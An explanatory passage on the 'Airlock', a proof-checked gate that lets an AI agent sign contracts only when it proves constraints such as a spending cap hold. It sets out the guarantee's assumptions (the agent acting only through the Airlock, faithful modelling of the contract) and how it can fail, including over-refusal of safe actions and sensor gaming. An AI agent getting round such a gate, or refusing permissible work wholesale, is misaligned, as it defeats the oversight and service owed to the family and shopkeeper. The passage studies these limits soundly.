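Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout the contract, whatever the agent is like. They checked their results with Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. The guarantee assumes that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as designed, the contract starts in a compliant state, and the model covers everything that can happen during an action. To protect the family in the real world, the Airlock's records must also be accurate, and the agent must have no way to act except through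 the Airlock.

The contract must also express what the family wants, and no proof can establish that it does. In the example of a flight and a hotel that don't match, every proof could be correct and the trip would still be useless. Two more clauses, requiring the dates and the cities to match, would prevent this if someone thinks of them before signing.

For the shop lease, the constraint could be that the shopkeeper's total commitments never exceed €25,000. Her agent could not prove this for the €1,900 lease, because in one case she would owe €95,304, so the Airlock would refuse to sign. A proof covers every case in the model, an assurance that a reader agent's table of outcomes can't give her. But somebody first has to translate the lease into the model. If the translator leaves out the renewal clause, the agent can prove that the limit holds, and the Airlock will sign the real lease even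 though the proof doesn't cover that clause.

Another drawback is that somebody has to write the formal contract. The agent may also fail to prove in time that a safe action is safe, so the shopkeeper could lose a good shop. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet evaluated how often this would happen. They recommend that any evaluation count rejected requests and completed tasks as well as violations, since a system that refused everything would never break a contract.

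An Airlock also can't repair a boiler. If both sides agreed, it could hold back part of the rent until a sensor in the shop read 19 degrees. But the landlord could still get the money without fixing the heating, by putting a hot-water bottle next to the sensor.
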